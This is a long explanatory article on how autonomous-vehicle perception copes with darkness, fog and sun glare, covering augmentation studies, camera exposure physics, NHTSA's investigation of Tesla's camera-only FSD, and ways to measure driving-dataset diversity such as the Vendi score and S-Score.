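Multiplying every pixel by the same factor darkens a picture but preserves its pattern of light and dark. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a lightness of 100 and the road behind it 140. If a darkening strength of 50% halves the lightness, the values become 50 and 70, and the coat is still darker than the road by the same proportion. At 90%, they are 10 and 14. Rounding to whole numbers erases most of the difference only near 100%, where the values are very small. This fits the experiment, in which the detector's confidence stayed steady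 until about 90% to 95% and then collapsed.

The sun lights a street fairly evenly, while headlights and street lamps at night create bright spots, deep shadows and reflections. *Sun Off, Lights On* (2024) explains that this light varies greatly from place to place and interacts with different materials in three dimensions, so editing a flat image reproduces it poorly. *NPSim* (2025) therefore reconstructs the shape of the scene from a daytime photograph and relights it with realistic light sources. Darkening a sharp daytime photograph also doesn't add the extra camera noise found in night photographs, or the motion blur that their longer exposures often cause.

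The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Pettersen and Zhu follow only the object that a detector recognises best, which is likely to be large and clear, while Mahin's scores cover every labelled object. But Mahin's best detector lost about a fifth of its score even on cars, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference.

### Retraining a racing car's detector

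Pettersen and Zhu also tested whether training on artificial weather makes a detector more robust. They used four versions of a YOLOv5s model that the autonomous racing team at Oxford Brookes University had trained to find the cones beside a track. The team trained the first version without bad-weather images. It trained the second on artificial images of the same seven conditions, plus extra images of orange cones, which had been rare in the original training set.

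On 100 real photographs of racetracks with artificial weather added, this training raised the average coefficient from 83.9% to 89.6%. The score for sun flare rose from 65% to 92.5%, and the score for brightness from 86.7% to 100%. Rain and darkness improved by only 2 to 5 points, and fog showed no clear pattern. Robustness to snow generally fell. The first version scored 72.4% in snow, and the best retrained version scored 69.7%.

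The team trained the third version on more artificial images and the fourth on natural photographs of bad conditions as well. Neither improved on the second version's average, though both stayed above the first's. Pettersen and Zhu suggest diminishing returns and possibly "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training erases something a network learned earlier. Small declines could also be due to chance, since there were only 100 test photographs and one model of each version.

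The gain in sun flare is large enough to be convincing for artificial flare. But the training and the test used the same kinds of effect, so the second version may have learned to cope with drawn circles of light and not with the sun. All the weather in the test was artificial, so the test was also unlikely to show anything the fourth version had learned from natural photographs. The extra orange cones may also have contributed to the improvement.

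### Whether the benefit carries over to real weather

Mohamed and Huang tested the same network in both artificial and real fog. They trained a Faster R-CNN on 270,000 photographs from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of American driving images. One version of the training set was clear, one had fog with a visibility of 150 metres, and one had fog at five densities, from 50 to 300 metres. The real test images were 1,140 photographs from *Seeing Through Fog*, a dataset from a different part of the world. These are the mean average precision scores:

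| Training images | Artificial fog, 150 m visibility | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Fog at one density | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Fog at five densities | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training on artificial fog raised the score on images with artificial fog by about a fifth and slightly lowered it on images with real fog. Most of the poor performance on the real images probably comes from the change of dataset. A network trained on only about 800 of the real foggy photographs scored 0.255 on other photographs from the same collection.

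Mohamed and Huang then trained the network on artificial fog before training it on the real foggy photographs. At the standard learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, this lowered the score from 0.255 to 0.245 with one fog density and 0.249 with five. At ten times that rate, the scores were 0.257 and 0.261. The evidence for a benefit is weak, because the researchers compared learning rates on the test images, and the network trained only on real fog appears to have kept the standard rate. They also did not try clear images in the first stage, so any gain might come from seeing more traffic rather than from the fog.

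The study offers some support for varied training data in simulation. Networks trained on 75% of the images, with five fog densities, scored about as well in artificial fog as networks trained on all the images with one density. However, the smaller varied set did significantly worse in one of four comparisons, and with three training runs each, the tests could easily miss other differences. Variety helped in real fog only after the networks had also trained on real foggy photographs.

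Shapiro and colleagues found more benefit at night. They rendered the same simulated drives in clear and bad conditions, and used the matching pairs to train a network that converts clear photographs into foggy, rainy or night-time ones. They compared its output with simple image edits, such as darkening, and with real bad-weather photographs. Each training set also contained ACDC's clear images, and all the tests used real ACDC photographs. The first two columns of scores are average precision for detection, and the last two are mean IoU for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. All scores are percentages.

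| Added to the clear images | Detection, night | Detection, all | Segmentation, night | Segmentation, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not reported | not reported | 57.81 | 75.09 |
| Simple edits | 22.00 | 32.51 | 60.61 | 75.86 |
| Generated weather | 22.05 | 33.02 | 60.48 | 76.48 |
| Real bad weather | 25.59 | 36.43 | 62.12 | 78.27 |

For segmentation, the "generated weather" set also included the simple edits and images from a second generator. At night, artificial images gave more than 60% of the improvement that real ones gave. In rain and snow they gave less than a quarter of it, and in fog they did not help. Simple edits did about as well at night as the far more elaborate generated images. Darkening images can therefore help in training even though it is too easy as a test.

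Real bad-weather photographs were clearly better for detection than either kind of artificial image. This may be partly because they show different traffic, while the artificial images only repeat the traffic in the clear-weather images.

Making artificial weather look more realistic does not reliably make it better for training. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, and the viewers preferred the new fog to an older method's in 93% of 440 comparisons. But when the researchers used each kind of fog to train networks before training them on real fog, the older method's colouring scored 0.279 and the new one 0.272, a difference well within the variation between runs. Realism may matter more for night scenes. *Sun Off, Lights On* reports that its three-dimensional relighting looked better than competing methods and gave better results when networks trained on day images were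 adapted to segment real night images.

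## Sunlight, glare and Tesla's low-visibility crashes

Pettersen and Zhu simulated sun flare by adding a pattern to a finished photograph. Real sunlight affects the image while the camera is recording it, and can erase an object before any network receives the image.

### Exposure, dynamic range and scattered light

A camera sensor is a grid of cells that collect light and turn it into electric charge. The amount of light they collect, called the exposure, depends on how long the shutter stays open and how wide the lens opening is. The camera can then amplify the signal, which is called gain. This brightens a dark picture but also strengthens its noise, the random variation between pixels. Each cell can hold only a limited charge, and once it is full, or saturated, more light doesn't raise its pixel value. A white truck and the bright sky behind it can therefore end up with the same value.

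Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light that a camera can record in one exposure. Engineers usually give it in decibels (dB):

dynamic range in dB = 20 × log₁₀(brightest / darkest)

A 60 dB camera covers a ratio of 1,000 to 1, and a 120 dB camera covers 1,000,000 to 1.

Suppose a 60 dB camera can record from 1 to 1,000 units of light, so it can see a pedestrian in the shade of a bridge who reflects 5 units. Then a low sun makes the wet road ahead shine at 20,000 units. If the camera cuts its exposure to a twentieth to record the road, its range becomes 20 to 20,000 units and the pedestrian is lost in the noise. If it keeps the old exposure, everything brighter than 1,000 units turns the same white. A 120 dB camera could record both, because its range could run from 0.02 to 20,000 units. Hard shadows cause a milder version of this problem on any sunny day, and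 their edges also add strong lines to the picture that aren't part of any object.

Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and on dirt or scratches on the glass in front of it, which spreads a veil of light over the picture. Take an object that sends 80 units of light to the camera from in front of a background that sends 100:

contrast = / background = (100 − 80) / 100 = 20%

If scattered light adds 300 units to both, the contrast becomes (400 − 380) / 400, or 5%.

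The difference is still 20 units, so software could in principle subtract the veil. Noise makes this harder. Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies randomly by about its square root. If each unit were one photon, the background would vary by about 10 units without the veil and 20 with it, so the 20-unit difference would fall from twice the noise to about the same size as the noise. Saturation can make the task impossible. If the cells were full at 350 units, they would record both the object and the background as 350. A wider dynamic range prevents the saturation but not the extra noise, because the light scatters before it reaches the sensor.

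*How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tests several ways of reducing glare in recorded images, including a new one that accounts for saturated pixels. The researchers report that the new method improved object detection, tracking, depth estimation and lane detection. Such processing can make a faint difference easier for a network to use, but it can't recover one that the sensor didn't record.

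### Experiments on light, shutter speed and gain

In *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, Wu and Tsotsos (2017) varied the light and the camera settings separately. They took 2,240 photographs of five objects, including a bicycle and a chair, at seven light levels between 50 and 3,200 lux. At each light level, they used every combination of eight shutter times, up to about 25 milliseconds, and eight gain settings, up to about 24 dB (a 16-fold amplification). They tested two older detectors based on hand-designed features, DPM and BoW, and two based on neural networks, R-CNN and SPP-net.

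At a given light level, each detector worked with only some of the camera settings. Detectors did best with short exposures and low gain in bright scenes, and with long exposures and high gain in dark ones. The best settings also differed between detectors. This is a problem for automatic exposure, which usually aims for a certain average brightness over the picture. In dim light, the camera's automatic setting overexposed the area around the object and added noise through high gain. The same rule can underexpose the rest of the picture when the sun is in view, because the sun raises the average.

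Wu and Tsotsos therefore recorded how well each detector scored at every setting, smoothed those scores to reduce the effect of chance, and used a light sensor to choose the setting with the best score for the current light. These are the resulting mAP50 scores:

| Detector | Chosen settings, light smoothing | Chosen settings, medium smoothing | Chosen settings, heavy smoothing | Automatic exposure |
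|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPM | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| BoW | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| SPP-net | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The paper names R-CNN as one of three detectors that improved, but according to its scores, R-CNN became slightly worse and the third was SPP-net. The two neural networks gained much less than the older detectors. The evidence is also limited, since each combination of light, shutter time and gain has only five images, one per object. The experiment shows that camera settings matter, but not how much they matter in glare, because 3,200 lux is dim compared with direct sunlight, which can reach about 100,000 lux.

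Training data may explain some of the sensitivity. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, recovered the camera settings for nearly 60% of the photographs in COCO. Almost 90% of these had short exposures and low to moderate ISO settings (800 or below). Four detectors trained on COCO performed as expected in that range and erratically outside it. The researchers caution that few test images had the unusual settings, and that those images may have shown different objects. Their shortest exposure category also includes exposures up to an eighth of a second, which would cover practically any daytime driving image. To check whether a dataset covers sunlight well, a developer would need much finer categories and a count of saturated pixels.

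### What training on glare can fix

The best evidence that data can help comes from traffic signs. Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022), in *GLARE*, recorded about 40 hours of video with dashboard cameras around Orlando, Florida, and extracted 2,157 images of signs in sun glare, covering 41 classes. They tested several detectors on these images after training them in three ways. The scores are average precision on the stricter measure (IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95):

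| Training images | Average score in glare |
|---|---|
| Signs without glare | 19.4% |
| Signs in glare | 39.6% |
| Both | 42.3% |

Training on glare doubled the score, so the images must contain information about the signs that the detectors trained without glare failed to use. But the signs without glare came from LISA, an older American dataset recorded with other cameras, so some of the improvement probably comes from training on the same roads and cameras as the test. Gray and colleagues discarded 300 of their 463 videos because those videos did not show signs and glare together. Training on clear images from that footage could have separated the effect of glare from the effect of familiar roads and cameras. The glare images also come from only 189 short stretches of video, about 11 images each. If images from one stretch appeared in both training and testing, the scores would be too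 high.

The dataset also leaves out the worst cases, because annotators could label only signs that they could see or track from one frame to the next. It therefore mostly tests how well networks handle unfamiliar appearance, which training data can improve, and not how they cope when the sensor loses information. Training data can't restore that information. A network might still use earlier frames or the layout of the road to guess that saturated pixels hide a vehicle, but it would then be relying on context, with the risks shown in the background experiments.

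### Detecting the glare itself

A system that can't see through glare might at least recognise it, then slow down or warn the driver. Yahiaoui, Uřičář and colleagues (2020), in *Let the sunshine in*, built two detectors for this purpose, one using conventional image processing and one using a convolutional network. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, lists the steps of the conventional method:

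1. Convert the colours of the image into a form that is easier to analyse.
2. Mark the pixels that exceed a brightness threshold, which adapts to the image.
3. Filter the marked areas by their geometry.
4. Group the remaining pixels into connected patches.

A white truck in sunlight can also form a large bright patch. The network is meant to reduce such mistakes by learning from the whole scene. Yahiaoui and colleagues consider the two methods complementary. They made their own dataset because no public one existed. It includes images of the sun in the sky, reflections from metal and glass, and wet roads where glare hides the lane markings.

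Glare detectors are also subject to distribution shift. In *Robust Glare Detection*, Esfahani (2021) writes that glare looks different in different cameras and varies with shutter speed and exposure, which makes a general detector hard to build, so he collected images from several cameras. A carmaker that changes its cameras, or the software that sets their exposure, may therefore need new training images even if the roads and weather stay the same.

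### The investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

US safety investigators are examining whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) fails to recognise poor visibility. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras to perceive the road, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over.

On October 17, 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

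On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, after which it will either close the case or seek a recall. The EA26002 document covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents.

In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, it had narrowed to a failure to detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated and to warn the driver. Tesla had introduced software to do both in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar from its cars. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

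A late warning has little value at high speed. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 45 metres before braking and another 64 while braking. To stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver needs the alert at least 109 metres away, or more than 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it at its original speed.

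Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the term means that the network works from raw sensor readings instead of processed pictures, the network could use detail that processing discards, but it could not recover detail from saturated cells or remove the noise that scattered light adds.

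NHTSA pursued these points in a July 2 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of its 24 requests bear on the difference between lost information and unfamiliar appearance. The agency asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many images of fog, glare and dust were used to train and test the software that detects poor visibility, and how many correct, missed and false detections that software made. Another request concerns a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

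The request that drew the most attention was for the communications, test records and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The original deadline was August 12, but *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer this and seven other requests. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

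### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar makes the system worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". He conceded in the same exchange that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek, a trade publication critical of FSD, says high-resolution radar is now widely available. It also reports that Tesla engineers had warned against removing radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras.

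Radar is physically well suited to the conditions NHTSA is investigating. It sends out its own radio waves, so sunlight doesn't blind it, and it measures distance and relative speed directly. Car radars commonly use waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog with little loss. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and gives a more detailed picture of shapes than ordinary radar. It works in darkness, but fog and dust scatter its much shorter waves, and bright sunlight adds noise.

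Musk's objection also has a technical basis. Ordinary radar locates objects only coarsely and may not distinguish a stopped car from a sign above the road. Suppose that in glare the cameras miss 20 of every 100 stopped vehicles and radar misses 10. If the failures are independent and the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 2 of the 100. But it also brakes for either sensor's false alarms. If the cameras cause one per 1,000 kilometres and radar causes five, the car may brake unnecessarily up to six times in that distance. In clear weather, the cameras might miss only 1 vehicle in 100, so radar would prevent less than one miss per 100 vehicles and still add its false alarms.

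In this invented example, radar helps most when the cameras perform worst. A system could give radar more weight in those conditions, but only if it can detect that its cameras are failing, an ability NHTSA doubts FSD has. A car with radar therefore still has to detect glare, but it then has another source of information, whereas a car with only cameras must slow down, stop or hand control to the driver.

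None of this shows that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. The contents of "Radar Saves Us" are not public, so Electrek's inference that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss rests only on the title, which is weak evidence. NHTSA has also asked for tests that Tesla ran in poor visibility before and after it moved to cameras alone. Comparing the same driving software with and without radar would give much better evidence than the title or Musk's messages.

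### What the crash reports can establish

NHTSA learned of most of the nine cases through the media or through its Standing General Order, which requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. For a fatal crash, the order applies if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Engagement in that window is weak evidence that the system caused the crash, since the driver may have taken over before impact.

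Without these reports, the public might never learn what role driver assistance played in a crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal New Jersey crash in August 2026, which is not one of the nine. Police said the driver had lost control and did not mention driver assistance, but Tesla's federal report listed the system as "Verified Engaged". The public version of that report hides other details that would help explain the crash.

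The reports also can't provide a crash rate. They cover nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, but how far these cars drove with FSD in glare, fog or dust is unknown. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would still not separate clear conditions from poor ones. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA opened a separate audit because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. These cases therefore can't show whether FSD does better or worse in glare than human drivers or cars with radar.

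Finding the cause of a single crash requires the car's own records, preferably raw sensor data, because compressed video can lose detail that the network received. If the recorded images show the vehicle ahead clearly and FSD did not detect it, recognition failed, and more varied training data might help. If saturated pixels hide the vehicle, the fix has to be a better camera, another sensor or an earlier warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the video, vehicle logs and alert times from each crash, and for an assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection.

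## Measuring how diverse a driving dataset is

If varied training data can help a detector, developers need a way to measure how varied their data are. In interviews for *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), people who build perception systems chose variation as the most important quality of data, ahead of correctness.

For *Measure dataset diversity, don't just claim it* (2024), Zhao, Andrews and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets and found that the accompanying papers often called the data diverse but rarely defined the word clearly. They recommend measurement theory, an approach from the social sciences. A dataset's creators would first state which kind of diversity they mean, then choose something countable to represent it, and check that the count is reliable (repeating it gives the same answer) and valid (it reflects what they meant).

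In AIhub's *Interview with Jerone Andrews* (2024), one of the researchers suggests using the number of countries as an indicator of geographic diversity. For a driving dataset, this count would be reliable but might not be a valid measure of diversity. If a dataset covered ten countries but 99% of its images came from one, a detector trained on it would learn little about traffic in the other nine.

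### Four kinds of diversity

Diversity in driving data can usefully be divided into four overlapping kinds, though this is a working division, not an established standard.

| Kind | What varies | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Measurable quantities, such as brightness or the distance between image features | Images ranging from noon glare to near darkness |
| Semantic | Objects, scenes, conditions and their combinations | Cyclists and roadworks, both in dry weather and in rain |
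| Social | People, by age, appearance, disability and way of using the road | Children, and adults in wheelchairs |
| Cultural | Regional vehicles, signs, clothing and road customs | Auto-rickshaws, and junctions where drivers rarely follow the formal rules |

A dataset can have a lot of one kind of diversity and little of another. A car that films the same suburb at every hour for a year collects images that vary widely in brightness, but it may never record an auto-rickshaw or a person in a wheelchair. Footage from twenty countries could be culturally diverse but semantically poor if it was all recorded on dry afternoons.

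The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) reports that driving datasets favour good weather and under-represent children, people with disabilities and many regions. Cultural differences affect not only how vehicles and signs look but also how vehicles behave in the recorded data, which depends partly on local attitudes to risk and to traffic rules, according to ERCIM News' *Cultural Contexts in AI Design*. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) count more than 600 driving datasets from nearly 50 countries but say that research relies heavily on a few of them, so much of the missing variety may already exist in less-used datasets.

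### Feature space and the Vendi score

Mathematical diversity is the easiest kind to calculate. A trained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its features. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in feature space, where similar images lie close together and the images in a varied dataset are widely spread.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turn this spread into an effective number of different images. The calculation starts with a table K that holds the similarity of every pair among n images. Identical images have a similarity of 1 and completely unrelated images a similarity of 0. Dividing the table by n and calculating its eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, that add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

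Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

Zero eigenvalues add nothing to the sum. If the images form groups, with identical images inside each group and no similarity between groups, each group has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its share of the images.

A set of two identical photographs of a bus and two identical photographs of an empty tunnel has a score of 2 if the two scenes are treated as unrelated. Each pair makes up half the set, so the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the entropy is ln 2. The score would be the same with only one photograph of each scene.

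A dataset with 1,000 copies of the bus photograph and one copy of the tunnel photograph has non-zero eigenvalues of 1000/1001 and 1/1001, an entropy of about 0.008, and a score of about 1.01. Adding a dataset's only image of a rare hazard therefore barely changes the score.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family whose members give different weight to rare items. At one extreme, the score is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, so the set of 1,001 images scores 2. But this version also counts tiny differences in full, so consecutive video frames, which are almost never identical, can inflate the score.

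The score also depends on how the user defines similarity. Suppose four images show a pedestrian by day, a pedestrian at night, a truck by day and a truck at night. If similarity depends only on the object or only on the light, the score is 2. If images that share either the object or the light have a similarity of 0.5, the score is 2.83. A developer therefore can't compare the Vendi scores of two datasets unless both scores use the same features and definition of similarity.

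Other formulas measure different aspects of diversity. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 of them and separates three components: how many categories there are, how evenly the items are spread among them, and how much the categories differ. The Vendi score combines all three in one number, so quite different datasets can get nearly the same score. A dataset split equally between two unrelated scenes scores 2, and one split 77%, 11.5% and 11.5% among three unrelated scenes scores almost exactly the same.

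The most common formula, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives on all three components in these tests. One known weakness is that it levels off as the number of distinct groups grows. For two, four and eight equal-sized groups, with identical images within each group and unrelated images across groups, the average distance is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. Su and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated points and on text, so their ranking may not hold for road images.

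### A score built from scene descriptions

Two street photographs can look alike and still differ in ways that matter to a driver, such as whether the car ahead is parked or pulling out. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Metric on Dataset Diversity and Redundancy Evaluation*, therefore compare descriptions of scenes instead of image features. A vision-language model describes each frame by choosing from more than 350 attributes in 28 categories, including weather, road layout, the behaviour of other road users and a rating of danger. A person corrects its mistakes. A program then links every frame to its attributes in a network diagram, or graph, and calculates five indicators:

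- the average overlap between the attributes of two frames
- how often the most common attributes recur
- how clearly the attributes form separate clusters
- the share of possible links that exist
- how evenly the frames are spread over low, medium and high danger

If one frame has the attributes rain, night, junction and pedestrian, and another has rain, night, junction and cyclist, they share three of the five distinct attributes, so their overlap is 0.6.

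The program compares each indicator with its value in a randomised version of the dataset, which keeps the frequency of each attribute but mixes up the combinations. The result is the S-Score:

penalty = (value in dataset − value in randomised version) / value in randomised version

S-Score = 1 − weighted sum of the five penalties

An average overlap of 0.6, compared with 0.4 in the randomised version, gives a penalty of 0.5. Overlap has a weight of 0.3, so this takes 0.15 off the score. Recurrence, clustering and danger each have a weight of 0.2, and the share of links has a weight of 0.1.

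The S-Score can detect repeated combinations of attributes in a dataset, but it can't show that night or snow is missing altogether. This is a serious drawback of comparing a dataset with a randomised version of itself. If a dataset contained 1,000 copies of one frame, mixing up the attributes would change nothing, so every penalty would be zero and the dataset would score 1, more than twice the best score in the study.

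The score also depends heavily on how many frames the calculation includes. Argoverse 1, an American dataset, scored 0.298 in full and 0.559 when the researchers reduced it to 836 frames. The reduced set scored higher than any of the full datasets, even though every scene in it is also in the full Argoverse 1 set.

### How well the driving score was validated

He et al. checked whether training a network on more images from a dataset improved it more when the dataset had a higher S-Score. The table compares the S-Score with two measures of spread in CLIP's image features. The last column, calculated from the paper's detection scores, shows a YOLO detector's relative gain between its smallest and largest training sets.

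| Dataset | S-Score | CLIP coverage radius | CLIP average distance | Detector's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 0.462 | 0.143 | 0.211 | 114% |
| KITTI | 0.377 | 0.133 | 0.202 | 76% |
| Cityscapes | 0.375 | 0.136 | 0.191 | 65% |
| Argoverse 1 | 0.298 | 0.125 | 0.198 | 3% |

The gains follow the order of the S-Scores exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24 with four datasets. But KITTI and Cityscapes have nearly the same S-Score, and the coverage radius gives the same ranking except that it reverses those two. The results therefore don't show that the S-Score is a better guide than CLIP features.

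Dataset size may explain part of the pattern. The researchers say they used the same number of training frames for each dataset, but the largest training sets ranged from 2,976 images for Cityscapes to 39,515 for Argoverse 1. Accuracy usually improves more slowly as a training set grows. In a test with another detector, the smallest Argoverse 1 set had 3,952 images, more than the whole Cityscapes set, so adding images to it would improve accuracy less, regardless of their variety.

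Stereo matching, which estimates distance from a pair of cameras, gave a different result. Argoverse 1 had the lowest S-Score but produced the largest improvement. According to He and colleagues, this task benefits from repetition, and they count the result as support for the score. The explanation may be right, but if a low score can mean either a small gain or a large one, researchers need to predict which to expect before testing each task. The researchers also chose the five weights themselves and acknowledge that other weights would change the ranking.

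### From an operational design domain to a coverage table

Semantic diversity needs a list of what the data should contain. The driving system's operational design domain can supply it. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes five steps:

1. Describe the operational design domain in ordinary language.
2. Divide the description into dimensions, such as weather, light and road type.
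3. List the scenarios that combine them, leaving out those that can't occur.
4. Match the images in the dataset to the scenarios.
5. Remove images that aren't needed and collect new ones for the gaps.

Five kinds of weather, three levels of light, four road types and six kinds of road user make 5 × 3 × 4 × 6 = 360 combinations. Adding eight yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the road is wet or the lens is dirty, raises the total to 92,160. Ruling out impossible combinations usually still leaves far too many to collect data for each one.

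This table shows one part of such a list, the number of images with cyclists in an invented dataset:

| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4,000 | 600 | 900 |
| Rain | 700 | 80 | 3 |
| Fog | 60 | 12 | 0 |

Only three images show a cyclist on a rainy night and none show one on a foggy night, although the totals look adequate, with 903 cyclist images at night and 783 in rain. If the developer requires at least 50 images for every combination, three of the nine fall short. Checking two dimensions at a time could miss these gaps, because the dataset might also contain plenty of cars on rainy nights.

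Filling a gap in a dataset through ordinary driving can be slow. If one frame in 100,000 shows a cyclist in fog at night, a developer would need about 5 million frames to find 50 such frames. Sending cars out on foggy nights or staging the scene would be quicker.

Gaps can also create spurious correlations. If every cyclist in the training set appears in daylight, a detector can learn that darkness means no cyclists. The University of York's *Data suitability* (2021) defines suitable data as having enough examples of relevant content and no unintended correlations.

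Deciding how many images each cell needs means trading balance against representativeness. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation for a data-checking tool, treats these as separate properties. A representative dataset contains fog as often as the car will meet it, which may be once in a hundred drives, while a balanced one contains as much fog as sunshine. A developer might train on balanced data, so that the network learns from enough rare cases, and use a representative test set to estimate how often the system will fail on the road. Rabe's scheme checks whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough and whether the distribution is unbiased, but he has yet to apply it to established datasets.

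### What large driving datasets leave out

A table shows gaps only in the dimensions it includes, and distance is easy to forget. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023), in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, checked whether six large datasets contained objects as far away as the distance a car needs to stop. Assuming braking at 7 metres per second squared and no reaction time, they calculated stopping distances of about 14 metres at 50 km/h, 55 metres at 100 km/h and 93 metres at 130 km/h.

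Hardly any labelled objects were more than 93 metres away. Beyond that distance, nuScenes had 2,464 vehicles and 6 pedestrians, Lyft Level 5 had 1,574 and 55, and A2D2 had 4 vehicles and no pedestrians. KITTI, ONCE and the Waymo Open Dataset had no vehicles or pedestrians that far away. Waymo had the most labelled three-dimensional boxes of the six, about 12 million, but its lidars' range was limited to 75 metres. The researchers conclude that none of the datasets has enough information for safe highway driving. A half-second reaction time would make the shortage worse, because a car at 130 km/h covers another 18 metres in that time.

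Diviš and colleagues also found long stretches of near-identical images from traffic jams and junctions, which enlarge a dataset but add little variety. They give the share of such images in nuScenes as 2.3% in one part of their paper and 9.55% in another, so the true share is uncertain.

Some of the other imbalances they report are less worrying. They found that 99.8% of objects lay in the lower half of the image, but most road users should appear there because they are on the ground, below the horizon. They also measured how far each dataset was from a uniform spread of distances. A uniform spread is a useful target only where it fits the task. For highway braking, the number of distant vehicles matters more than whether every distance is equally common.

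### Dataset safety requirements

Engineers can turn such gaps into requirements that a dataset must meet before anyone uses it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this under ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers link each safety requirement for the system, and each part of its operational design domain, to a requirement for the data. They also check the data for nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

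Two of these relate most directly to diversity. Completeness means the data cover the intended conditions, so a system meant to work at night needs night images. Independence means information does not leak between the training and test sets. Putting neighbouring video frames in both sets violates independence, and so can recording both sets on the same streets in the same weather. The test then measures how well the network remembers those streets rather than how well it handles new ones.

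Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using methods from safety engineering to find missing requirements. In one method, engineers apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For instance, applying "no" to pedestrians at night leads them to check whether the dataset has such images and what the car might do if it doesn't.

The paper's worked examples are much narrower than these principles. One requires at least 10,000 fully labelled images for training and validation, which 10,000 labelled frames from the same traffic jam would satisfy. Another accepts only pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden, which excludes some of the people who are hardest to see. A requirement on diversity would have to name the conditions, set a minimum for each combination and count separate drives instead of frames.

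### Whether a high score predicts robustness

A diversity score can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with driving. Suppose 900 road images have a Vendi score of 50, and someone adds 100 holiday photographs that are unrelated to the road images and to one another. The photographs alone score 100. Friedman and Dieng's rule for combining unrelated sets gives the new total:

exp(entropy of the shares 0.9 and 0.1) × 50^0.9 × 100^0.1 ≈ 1.38 × 33.8 × 1.58 ≈ 74

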